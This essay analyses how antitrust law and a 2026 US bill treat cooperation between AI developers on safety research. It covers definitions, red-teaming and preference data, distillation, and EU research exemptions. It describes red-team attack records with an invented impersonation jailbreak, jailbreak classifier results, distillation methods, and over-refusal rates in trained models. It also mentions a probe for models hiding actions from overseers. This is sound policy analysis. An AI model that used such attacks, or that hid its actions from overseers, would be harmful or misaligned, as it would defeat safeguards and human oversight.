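Past cases give only a rough idea of how long such a judgement lasts. RLHF took five years to reach ChatGPT, while process supervision appeared on a list of capability improvements after seven months. Researchers used the 2022 work on induction heads to design a new architecture that same year. Ren and colleagues advise rechecking benchmarks whenever new training techniques come into use, and the same advice suits joint projects. An approval should probably stand for no more than a year without review. It should lapse sooner if the partners move to a much larger model, the method starts working in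 a new field, or someone on a product team asks for the code.

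## How laws and institutions define AI safety research

A lawyer who can't forecast what a project will do for the partners' products can still limit what the partners work on. That takes a definition of safety research that somebody outside the project can apply. The definition could rest on any of five things:

- Purpose: the partners may do research that they undertake to make AI systems less likely to cause harm.
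- Risk: they may work on listed dangers, such as biological weapons.
- Method: they may use listed techniques, such as red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults.
- Measured effect: they may pursue work that improves safety without improving capabilities.
- Later use: they may research what they like, but may use the results only for safety.

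Defining safety research by its purpose is the most flexible approach because it covers techniques that nobody has invented yet, but almost anyone working on RLHF can honestly describe a safety aim. A list of risks is more concrete, though work on a listed risk may still greatly improve capabilities. A list of methods is the easiest to check and probably the quickest to go out of date. A definition by measured effect, such as Ren and colleagues' idea of counting progress only when safety improves more than capability, depends on results that don't exist when the partners sign. Restricting later use leaves the research itself unrestricted, but someone then has to monitor how each company uses the results for years.

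### The 2026 bill

The U.S. Congress is considering a definition that combines risk, purpose and later use. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsor the Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), introduced on 23 July 2026. The House bill of the same name (H.R. 9914, 2026) has nine sponsors from both parties.

The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could give each other information or assistance, including software, data and staff, to deal with certain risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI in order to reduce those risks. The bill covers six:

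1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, distilling, weaponising or developing AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
2. substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
3. serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it
4. a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, restrict or shut down an AI system
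5. AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these dangers
6. unauthorised access to AI that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

Sharing a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a biological weapon would clearly fit. Work on hallucination, bias or flattery usually would not, although safety researchers study all three. Distillation is prominent because American developers have complained about it all year. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, reports that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

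Companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. Read literally, that would exclude nearly every commercial safety project, so the bill allows other purposes to account for "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action. American charity law has a very similar test. Treasury regulations deny charitable status to an organisation if more than an insubstantial part of its activities serves some other purpose. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a single substantial non-educational purpose disqualifies an organisation from an exemption for educational bodies, however many educational purposes it also has.

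Judges would not have to follow that case here. If they did, a shared training method that both partners also wanted for commercial reasons would probably fail. Some work to prevent distillation might fail too, since a company that stops a Chinese lab from copying its model protects its own sales as well as national security.

The drafters changed what the exclusivity requirement applies to. In the June draft, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), protection depended on how much of the *use* of the information or assistance served other purposes. In a Senate amendment of 13 July, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) after *Senate Resolution 801*, it depended on how much of the information or assistance itself served other purposes. In the bill introduced ten days later, it depends on how much of the action does. The change helps a company that shares a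 jailbreak defence in good faith. Under the June wording, the company might have lost its protection if its partner later used the defence to improve a product.

The current bill addresses later use mainly by requiring whoever receives the information or assistance to use it for a covered security purpose and to have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. The bill does not define "reasonable", and it requires companies only to limit other uses, not to prevent them. A company could keep shared code and data from its product team, but its engineers would still remember what they had learned.

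The exemption is an affirmative defence, so an accused company must raise it and prove good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that both are more likely than not. Because the exemption doesn't stop anyone from suing, it only partly addresses Felstead's worry that the cost of an investigation alone could make a company drop a lawful project.

For agreements to delay or limit AI, the bill also requires the companies to first send the Justice Department a written notice that identifies the risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need to wait for approval, and the department must not make the notice public. The bill lists conduct that the exemption for sharing information and assistance does not permit, including price fixing, dividing markets and boycotts. That list does not apply to agreed delays, presumably because an agreement to hold back products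 would often resemble the listed conduct. Price fixing disguised as a delay should still fail the exclusive-purpose test.

The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The companies would have immunity only if they could prove their defence. Even then, the attorney general might win by showing that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, perhaps because an American pause would let a Chinese developer take the lead. Showing harm to customers would not be enough. Courts would therefore not have to weigh safety against competition, but much would depend on whether the conduct fitted the definition. The June draft gave the government more power, because companies lost their immunity if the attorney general or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive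 acts.

Neither bill appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. H.R. 9914 went to the House Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), listed no later action as of late August. Supporters also sought an antitrust exemption through the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year, apparently only for a time.

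Opposition has grown since the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The July bill is narrower, but it would also cover a coordinated slowdown if the companies met its tests.

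### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Much of the bill's wording comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the case for copying it. Its writers had developed an earlier proposal, and their organisation advised the bill's sponsors. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Their statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and companies remained nervous. Congress passed the Act 20 months later. It may not have legalised much, but it gave company lawyers a statute to rely on.

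The 2015 Act protects exchanges of a fairly narrow kind of information, chiefly technical facts about attacks and defences against them. Knowing an attacker's network address gives a rival almost no help with its own product. Some information about AI is similar. To catch distillation, for example, companies could compare suspicious accounts, their network origins and behaviour, and hashed prompts (scrambled versions that companies can match without revealing the text). Joint alignment research is different because a better training method helps the recipient build a better model.

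The AI bill also protects more than its predecessor, the 2015 Act, which has no exemption for agreements to delay a product. The Act expressly withholds protection from exchanges of customer lists and of information about future competitive planning. The AI bill leaves both off its own list of unprotected exchanges. Companies could hardly agree to delay a model without discussing their plans, but the omission also applies to ordinary safety exchanges. But the AI bill also adds the explicit burden of proof and, for delays, the notice to the Justice Department.

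Congress originally set the 2015 Act to expire after about ten years, but the AI bill has no expiry date. That is a weakness in a field where a technique can move from safety research into products within months. One specialist surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that technology could make a statutory exemption obsolete, and preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily.

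### What institutions mean by AI safety

Institutions outside Congress usually define AI safety in order to organise research, so their definitions can be broad. The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities from an international conference in 2025, divides technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. These categories describe the field sensibly but would work poorly in a contract, since "developing trustworthy systems" could cover much of the work of building a commercial model. The document's discussion of areas of mutual interest is more useful to a lawyer. It suggests that even competitors can work together on matters such as verification and risk-management standards, which give nobody much of an advantage.

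The International AI Safety Report is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries. Its first full edition, in January 2025, sorted risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which included job losses and market concentration. A contract that covered every risk in the report would therefore give the largest developers a reason to meet and discuss their own market dominance.

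Government institutes have narrower definitions, but they revise them. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the government dropped bias and freedom of speech from its focus to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and now emphasizes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Companies could copy either list of dangers into a contract. Referring to an institute's remit instead would be riskier, because a new minister could change what the companies were allowed to do.

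The Frontier Model Forum's three categories (vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern) come closest to a usable contract term, since the members have already signed an agreement based on them. But the categories govern what companies tell each other, not what they may build together, and the companies still have fears despite the agreement. Just Security quotes testimony by the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

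### Four projects under five definitions

Suppose two frontier developers propose four joint projects:

- preference training that teaches models to refuse requests for help with weapons without refusing harmless requests
- an interpretability tool, in this case a probe that detects when a model is hiding its actions from the people overseeing it
- an elicitation suite of hacking tasks, with a grader and a scaffold
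- a jailbreak classifier, which is a separate, smaller model that screens prompts and blocks attempts to get weapons advice

The table applies the July bill's tests for purpose and risk. The method test allows evaluation, interpretability and monitoring but not training. A project passes the effect test if it leaves general capability scores unchanged or lower, and it passes the use test if the partners can realistically keep the results out of product development.

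| Project | Purpose | Risk | Method | Measured effect | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Doubtful | Partly | Fails | Depends on the model | Fails |
| Interpretability tool | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes as a monitor | Passes with controls |
| Elicitation suite | Passes | Passes | Passes | Unclear | Passes with controls |
| Jailbreak classifier | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

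Preference training does worst, although it is one of the main ways to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Bai and colleagues found that harmlessness training works badly without helpfulness data, but helpfulness data such as comparisons of two answers about a tax form address none of the six risks. Both partners would also want fewer needless refusals for commercial reasons. The measured effect of preference training could also change with the size of the model. Sun and colleagues' method would pass on their smaller model but fail on the larger one, because the larger model's general test scores rose.

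The interpretability tool passes as long as the partners use it only to monitor a model. If one partner uses the probe as a reward in training, as Prasad and colleagues did to reduce hallucinations, the measured effect may change and the use restriction becomes much harder to enforce. A probe built to detect invented facts would probably fail the risk test from the start.

The method and use tests can give opposite answers for the elicitation suite. Running hacking tasks to measure a model is evaluation, but Zhuo and colleagues turned such tasks into training data that substantially improved their models. Even without training, the effect is unclear, because a good scaffold may also help the same model with ordinary programming. An effect test that also required a gain in safety would exclude the suite, because measuring a model does not make it safer.

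The classifier passes every test because it stays outside the main model and does one job. It still has commercial value, since customers benefit if it blocks fewer harmless prompts, and a reliable one might let a company release a model it would otherwise hold back. A judge who read "exclusive purpose" very strictly could therefore object even to this project. But the definitions agree fairly well on tools separate from the model, and differ mostly on work that changes its training or could easily be used to do so.

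### Whether the distinction makes sense

Some critics think better-worded definitions would not help because safety and capability are not separate subjects. Researchers often describe alignment as getting an AI system to do what its users or developers intend, and users mostly intend it to do useful work well. By that description, a model that successfully repairs more of the programs users ask it to fix is both better aligned and more capable. If this is right, no definition based on the content of the research can separate safety from capability.

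Christiano avoids part of this difficulty by defining alignment more narrowly, as *trying* to do what the person wants. By this definition, a well-meaning programming assistant is aligned even if it is clumsy. Faster chips make models more capable without changing what they try to do, so a good deal of capabilities work is not alignment work. But engineers cannot reliably observe what a model is trying to do, and RLHF can change both its aims and its competence in the same training run. The critics therefore have a strong case about preference training and a much weaker one about chips or jailbreak classifiers.

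Lawmakers often regulate categories with blurred edges by purpose and use. American tax law lets car owners deduct the costs of business driving but not of family trips, and requires records to prove which was which, so it doesn't need to define a business car. Export controls can likewise allow a company to sell a machine tool to a car factory but not to a missile factory. The July bill uses the list of risks to roughly define the field, then relies on purpose, internal controls and the burden of proof to handle dual-use projects.

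Under the bill, the companies would bear the burden of proof, so they would lose the exemption if the evidence were evenly balanced. That may not be very serious for joint research, because a court would usually apply the rule of reason and might well find the project lawful. Losing the exemption could be decisive for an agreement to delay a model, because a court might apply the per se rule.

A company's purpose is hard to prove because the company writes most of the documents that a court would use to judge its motives, and a competent lawyer will make sure that the first memo about a project describes a danger. Later use is easier to prove because training logs and code repositories can show whether shared data went into a product. That is a good reason to give use more weight than stated purpose, as the June draft did, but a company would then need a way to check what its partner was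 doing.

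## Shared red-teaming and preference data

Developers that cooperate on safety may want to exchange red-teaming data, which records attacks on their models, and preference data, which records which answers people preferred. A partner's use of shared data is harder to check than its use of any other shared work. An engineer can copy the data into a training run in minutes. Records that teach a model to refuse requests for help with poisoning someone can also help a rival improve its product or imitate the model that wrote the answers.

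### What the records contain

A red-teaming record describes one attempt to make a model misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) lists the fields that Anthropic recorded. The table shows example entries for an invented case in which a tester tries to get an assistant that is helping to plan a surprise party to reveal the address.

| Field | Invented entry | What a rival could learn |
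|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The tester claims to be the caterer. The assistant refuses once, then gives the address. | The model's exact words, and a fault |
| Tester's plan | Pretend to be delivering the cake | An attack that works |
| Tester's rating, 0 to 4 | 4 | How easily the model gives way |
| Automated harmlessness scores for the worst reply and for the plan | −1.8 and 0.4 | What the maker's own preference model treats as harmful |
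| Model size and type | 52 billion parameters, trained with RLHF | How the maker builds its models, and which designs fail |
| Tester's number and hiring platform | 118, Upwork | Very little |
| Tags | Privacy, deception | Which harms the maker tracks |

For a model already on sale, the transcript and the plan are the most sensitive fields, because together they are working instructions for an attack. For an unreleased model, the model's size and type may be more sensitive. Tags are scarce because people have to add them afterwards. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) reports tags on only 742 of Anthropic's 38,961 attacks.

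A preference record contains a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer the judge chose. Suppose a user asks for an eggless cake for eight people. Answer A is a short recipe, answer B is the same recipe after three paragraphs on the history of baking, and the judge picks A. The record may also show how strongly the judge preferred that answer and which model wrote each one. Bai and colleagues asked judges how strong each preference was and discarded the weakest ones.

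Fifty thousand preference comparisons would show how long a company likes its model's answers to be, when it wants the model to refuse, and which subjects it pays people to cover, though a single comparison reveals almost nothing. A sudden batch of comparisons about spreadsheets would suggest that the company is working on a spreadsheet product.

### Anthropic's 2022 dataset

Anthropic published both preference and red-teaming data in 2022. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and Ganguli and colleagues added 38,961 attacks written by 324 crowdworkers. Paying the workers cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing brought the total to at least ten times that.

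In April 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic argued that developers should keep alignment data separate from commercial data and share it openly. They feared that safety would suffer if alignment became part of companies' "commercial moats", and they saw no way that alignment data could be used for harm. But Ganguli and colleagues, also at Anthropic, soon warned that anybody could use their red-team attacks to train a deliberately harmful model. They advised people to use the attacks only for research and for building classifiers that detect harmful text, and not to treat them as a complete list of possible harms. However, Anthropic released the data under the permissive MIT licence, which doesn't require users to follow this advice.

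Within two years, other developers and researchers had turned this safety dataset into a general research tool. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) report that developers had used the comparisons to train more than 200 models. They also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cited the work of Bai and colleagues, and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most cited it as background or used the data as a convenient benchmark for methods of training on human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, tested direct preference optimisation on the data.

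### How useful the data is for training

A rival could use the preferred answers as supervised training examples, but the harmlessness data would work badly for this. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred answers and judged only 11.8% acceptable. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by writing nonsense or not understanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, though less so than the alternative. This was partly because the workers picked the worse answer at each turn and continued the conversation from there. Bai and colleagues had warned that this was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour.

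Good answers are far more valuable to a competitor. Zhuo and colleagues improved their models with only a small set of successful hacking runs, so a few hundred transcripts of a strong model completing difficult tasks could be worth more than tens of thousands of insults and evasions.

Comparisons can be useful even when both answers are bad, because a reward model only has to learn which is better. Chehbouni and colleagues trained some versions of three small, older models on the helpfulness comparisons alone and others on the full dataset. They then counted refusals of unsafe prompts and of safe prompts that look dangerous.

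| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 26.0% |

The models trained only on helpfulness data refused almost no safe prompts. Those trained on the full data were much more cautious, but they also picked up its flaws. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. The researchers link this to how often each group appears in the harmful conversations. The same can happen to a company that trains on a partner's data.

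Preference data also goes out of date. A reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, which is one reason Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons and updated their models roughly every week. A frontier developer would gain little from comparisons of a 2022 model's answers, and much more from comparisons of answers generated this month.

A developer can benefit from shared preference data without retraining its main model. Ganguli and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each message, then used a preference model to pick the two least harmful. This system was the hardest to attack of the four they tested at every model size, although they thought this was because its answers tended to be evasive.

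Red-team transcripts are best suited to training a safety classifier, which needs examples of what to block. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that classifiers had cut the success rate of a large set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. It had trained them mostly on text that AI models generated for the purpose. Bai and colleagues had earlier rejected most harmful requests using few or no harmful examples, by flagging requests that looked unlike ordinary ones. Partners may therefore not need each other's transcripts in bulk, because a few examples of a new attack might be enough for each partner to generate the rest.

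### Datasets from 2025

Dolci, the preference set that Bhalla and colleagues examined, shows how learning from preferences has become harder to distinguish from imitating another model. For many of the pairs in the set, which Ai2 released in 2025, Ai2 took the preferred answer from a large model in Alibaba's openly licensed Qwen3 family and the rejected answer from a tiny one, without asking people to judge them. Training on such pairs moves a model towards the large Qwen model's way of answering.

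MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, shares much less. It launched a safety test called AILuminate in December 2024 and added a French version in February 2025. The original test has about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps half hidden for official tests and has openly released a sample of 1,200. It publishes each model's grade but not its answers, so competitors can practise on the released prompts without getting another model's answers to imitate.

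### Distillation and the terms against it

Developers routinely distil their own models, training a smaller, cheaper one on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation also works on other companies' models. *DistillGuard* (2026) cites Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, small open models that became much more capable by training on answers from commercial ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to collect exchanges with Claude. MiniMax collected over 13 million, mainly on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot collected 3.4 million and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek collected only about 150,000, but it had Claude grade answers against a rubric, in effect using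 Claude as a reward model.

Developers use their terms of service to try to prevent this. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* forbid using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing models. Copyright may not help, because it may not cover a model's outputs at all (Karim, 2026, *Stealing the mind of a machine*). Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, criticizes US policy for calling it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing but an attack when Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models.

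A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that developers find it hard to stop rivals from buying conversations that third parties have collected. A shared archive of red-team transcripts would be another such collection, and every member's outputs would be only as secure as the least secure member. Some developers want such outputs. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

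The terms also hinder safety work between the companies that wrote them. A red-team transcript consists largely of a model's outputs. If OpenAI sent Anthropic a transcript of a new jailbreak succeeding against one of its models, and Anthropic trained Claude to resist that jailbreak, Anthropic would literally be using OpenAI's output to develop a competing model. The companies can solve this by giving each other permission. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, for schools, allow exceptions that the company expressly approves. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) let customers use outputs to build classifiers, as long as they did not distribute or sell the classifiers, and OpenAI's services agreement still refers to a "Permitted Exception". A similar permission to train only classifiers would be easy to write, but permission to train the main model would be much harder to limit to safety.

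Typical safety exchanges are small, which is somewhat reassuring. Anthropic's whole red-team release was about a quarter the size of DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, and most of it was short conversation. Sharing transcripts of agents carrying out long hacking or programming tasks is riskier, because the Chinese companies were after those abilities.

### When exchanged data is competitively sensitive

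Sharing data can raise antitrust concerns even if nobody trains on it. American courts usually judge information exchanges under the rule of reason. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that swapped salary data, a federal appeals court considered how current and specific the data was and whether the public could see it.

Health-care guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC once set numerical limits based on similar considerations. The agencies would not ordinarily challenge an exchange of price or wage data if a third party ran it and the data was more than three months old. Each figure also had to combine data from at least five companies, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and nobody could be identified as the source of particular data. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, and it never covered anything like AI research, but the considerations carry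 over reasonably well.

Three months is an arbitrary age threshold for shared AI data. A better test is whether the company still sells the model or a close relative of it. Unfortunately, old attacks that still work on new models are the most sensitive to share and also the most useful.

How much shared red-teaming data reveals about a product depends on how detailed it is. A rival learns little about any product from a warning that role-playing prompts can defeat safeguards. A table of attack success rates for each version of an unreleased model would show how fast its developer was fixing problems, and perhaps when the model would be ready to launch.

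Removing a company's name from shared data may not hide which company supplied it, because models have recognisable phrasing and there are few frontier developers.

Data that everyone can obtain on equal terms is rarely competitively sensitive, so Anthropic's 2022 data release raised little antitrust concern. But publishing an attack that works on a current model also gives that attack to people who would misuse it.

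Ordinary preference data is probably less sensitive under these tests than its commercial value suggests, because it need not reveal future products or dates. The antitrust risk increases when the data comes from a model in development or reveals which new skills the company is paying for.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation: share only totals or averages | Outputs, individual faults and, with enough contributors, each company's results | Nobody can reproduce or fix a particular fault |
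| Hashing: share scrambled prompts for matching | The text of prompts, which nobody can train on in this form | Finds only repeats of known prompts |
| Neutral holder: an outside body keeps the records | Raw data from the other members | Slower warnings, and one archive for thieves to target |
| Classifier-only use: members may train filters but not their main models | Product competition, if members obey | Faults in the main model remain |

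Aggregation does little to conceal each company's results when few companies contribute. If three companies learn that jailbreaks succeed 10% of the time on average, a company whose own rate is 4% can calculate that the other two average 13%. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's exact figure.

Hashing is better suited to finding distillers than to safety research. Only identical prompts match, because changing even a comma changes the hash, and Anthropic found that distillers send tens of thousands of variations on a prompt. Looser matching would catch more variations but reveal more about the text. Hashing also doesn't hide a prompt from a company that can guess it, because the company can hash its guess and compare. Companies can also exchange other clues, and Anthropic already shares technical indicators of distillation with other labs.

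Both Anthropic teams wanted something like a neutral holder for such data. Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a high-quality preference dataset, and Ganguli and colleagues wanted a neutral forum to discuss releases. Competitors have accepted an outside body, MLCommons, for testing, but it is less clear that they would give one a complete record of their models' current weaknesses.

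A classifier-only rule depends on catching members who break it. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) calculates that a large enough penalty can deter distillation completely if detection is reliable. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, offer a possible test. They train some comparison models on the original model's reasoning and others without it, then check which group the suspect model resembles. In a preliminary experiment with small models, the test caught every distilled model at a 2% significance level. Training comparison models at frontier scale would be extremely expensive, and a few thousand safety transcripts in a vast training run would probably leave a much fainter trace. Altering the transcripts before sharing them is not a reliable alternative, since *DistillGuard* finds that defences applied to a model's outputs generally fail to prevent distillation.

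A neutral holder could avoid most of this policing by training the classifier itself and giving members only the finished classifier. No member would see another's transcripts, so none could train on them. The members would still need another way to fix their main models. Perhaps the holder could describe each new type of attack in a paragraph, and each company could write its own examples.

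## From joint research to products

A rule that lets partners use shared data only to train classifiers limits how they use the results of joint work. Lawyers call using those results exploitation, and competition law treats it more strictly than the research before it. This distinction suits AI much less well than industries in which a discovery takes years to become a product, because an AI developer can start using a new training method in its products almost as soon as its engineers understand it.

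### Why joint research gets lenient treatment

Suppose two drug companies jointly discover how a protein causes inflammation. Each must still find its own molecule, test it on patients, arrange to manufacture it and persuade doctors to prescribe it. The companies compete at each of these stages, so patients lose little from the joint discovery and may get two drugs sooner. If the companies instead set up a joint business to make and sell one drug, they set its price and output together. This is joint exploitation, meaning the shared use, licensing or sale of what a research collaboration produced.

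The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, follows this reasoning in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It thinks research agreements without joint licensing, production or marketing rarely restrict competition, unless they make the partners compete less to innovate. In its previous research regulation, from 2010, it drew the line at "the stage of industrial application". Even before that stage, it worried about partners who agree not to do other research in the same field, because each gives up the chance to get ahead of the others.

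The United States made a similar distinction between joint research and joint production in the 1980s. *Antitrust Law*, a chapter of a 1984 American report, records complaints that uncertain rules and heavy penalties discouraged companies from doing research together. That year Congress passed a law to protect joint research ventures, but it did not extend the protection to joint production until 1993.

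### No factory in between

It is hard to say where industrial application begins in AI. Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, jointly build a method that reduces false statements. A probe marks claims the model has probably invented, and training rewards the model for correcting or withdrawing them. Prasad and colleagues used a similar method with Gemma. A model that misleads people less often is safer, and it is also easier to sell to hospitals and law firms.

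A's engineers put the method into a product by adding a reward to a training run A had already planned. They use the same computers and much of the same code as the researchers, and some of them may be the researchers. Most customers reach the model over the internet, so they get the improvement on the day A releases it.

A still has to fit the probes to its own model, check that the method works at a larger scale and make sure that the model has not lost other knowledge. This might take weeks or months, but it is the same kind of work as the research. A and B therefore have no long later stage in which they have to build different things.

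The legal definition of research does little to separate it from production. In EU law, research includes experimental production, technical testing and building facilities "up to demonstrator scale". A company may study the model from a full-size training run, sell it or do both, and it might not decide which until it has seen the results. The same run could therefore count as an experiment at first and as production later.

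### The EU exemption as a test

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* exempts research agreements from the Article 101 prohibition if they meet certain conditions. Lawyers call it a block exemption because companies that meet the conditions don't have to justify their agreement individually. A and B's project shows where those conditions fit AI badly.

The Regulation defines exploitation broadly, covering making or distributing a product, applying a technology, licensing rights, and passing on the know-how needed for any of these. But exploitation is *joint* only if the partners use a common team, jointly assign the work to a third party, or divide it between themselves. If A and B each use the method to train their own model and sell their models independently, they are exploiting the method separately.

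Restricting each other's use of the results, for example to certain fields, counts as dividing the work. If A and B agree to use the method only for safety, their agreement probably covers joint exploitation as well as research. A clause meant to keep the project away from products may therefore move the agreement into the category that competition law treats more strictly.

All partners must also have full access to the final results, for both further research and exploitation, as soon as they are available. One partner may charge another for access, but not so much that the price effectively prevents it. Partners that divide up exploitation may limit access for exploitation but not for further research. The only other exception is for research institutes, academic bodies and companies that carry out research for others without normally exploiting it, which may agree to use the results for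 research alone.

A and B could therefore limit a university partner to research, but they couldn't stop each other from using the method to study how to build better models. A clause allowing "safety research only" would probably fail this condition.

If the partners do not exploit the results jointly, the agreement must also give each of them access to any existing know-how of the other's that is indispensable for exploiting the results. If the method works only with A's private collection of checked facts, B must be able to obtain that collection at a reasonable price. A research-only project could therefore require A to share more of its private technology than it wanted to. A and B can avoid this by designing the method to work with public data, or with data that each company can collect for itself.

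The market share limit would probably exclude most pairs of leading developers from the exemption. If the partners compete, their combined share must not exceed 25% of the relevant product and technology markets when they sign. If A has 18% of sales of general-purpose AI models and B has 12%, their combined share is 30% and they do not qualify. If the relevant market were all office software, they would be far below the limit. Companies normally use the previous year's sales, or a three-year average if that year was unrepresentative, although an average is not very informative in an industry that changes so quickly. Gavin (2023), in *New Block Exemption For R&D Agreements*, expects market shares to be hard to calculate accurately for emerging technologies.

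No limit applies to early research that is not yet closely related to a particular product. The 2017 experiments with RLHF on Atari games might have qualified, but research on improving models already on sale would not.

An agreement above the limit may still be lawful. The European Commission gives the example of two companies that make a vehicle component and have market shares of 15% and 20%. They combine their research on a version that would make vehicles use less fuel, but each continues to make and sell its own components. The Commission thinks this is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably, because there are three other significant manufacturers and a major manufacturer has brought out a new version in each of the last three years.

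A and B's project is similar, except that the benefit is fewer falsehoods instead of lower emissions. Their case would be weaker if few other developers could match them. The Commission reaches the opposite conclusion about two companies that have the only prototypes of a new electronic component and agree to develop just one. It would probably withdraw their exemption, even though cooperation would bring the component to market in under a year instead of about 18 months. So if B already has a promising method of its own for reducing false statements, and nobody else is close, B should keep working on it.

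If the partners exploit the results separately, the exemption lasts as long as the research. If they exploit them jointly, it lasts for seven years from when the product or technology first goes on the EU market. After that, it continues while their combined market share is no more than 25%, and for two calendar years after the year in which they first exceed that threshold. Seven years is a long time in AI; seven years ago, OpenAI had only just released the full version of GPT-2.

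Certain "hardcore" restrictions remove the exemption from the whole agreement. They include fixing prices and limiting output or sales, with some exceptions for joint exploitation. The most important one for AI developers is restricting independent research. A and B may not stop each other from doing research in an unconnected field at any time, or in the same or a connected field after their project ends. During the project, they can agree not to work on rival methods in its field without automatically losing the exemption.

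This makes it difficult to keep the method out of capabilities research. Suppose A promises not to use what it learns from the joint project in its own programming research. If programming is unconnected to the project's field, the promise could be a hardcore restriction from the first day. If the two are connected, it could become one when the project ends.

American law has no comparable checklist. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act has no market share limit and does not require partners to give each other full access to the results. But it does not cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to prevent misuse of confidential contributions or results. The two systems therefore treat independent research fairly similarly. A and B sell in both places, so in practice they would have to follow the stricter European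 conditions.

European lawyers don't find those conditions easy to apply. The law firm Bristows argues in *The new EU R&D block exemption and guidelines* that some of the Commission's 2023 changes increased legal uncertainty in an already difficult area.

### Restricting the field of use

A field-of-use restriction is a licence term that lets a company use a technology only for stated purposes. In its 2026 licensing guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a moulding technology that could make many plastic goods but which the licensee may use only for bottles. A safety-only licence is an attempt to apply the same idea to AI.

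American courts have long accepted such terms in patent licences. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Talking Pictures Corp. v. Western Elec. Co.* (1938). According to the opinion on FindLaw, the patented amplifiers were useful in several fields, including sound equipment for cinemas. A manufacturer licensed for private uses such as home radio sold amplifiers to a company that it knew would put them in cinemas. The Court held that a patent owner may license an invention for some fields and not others, and that both the manufacturer and the buyer, which knew about the limit, had infringed the patents.

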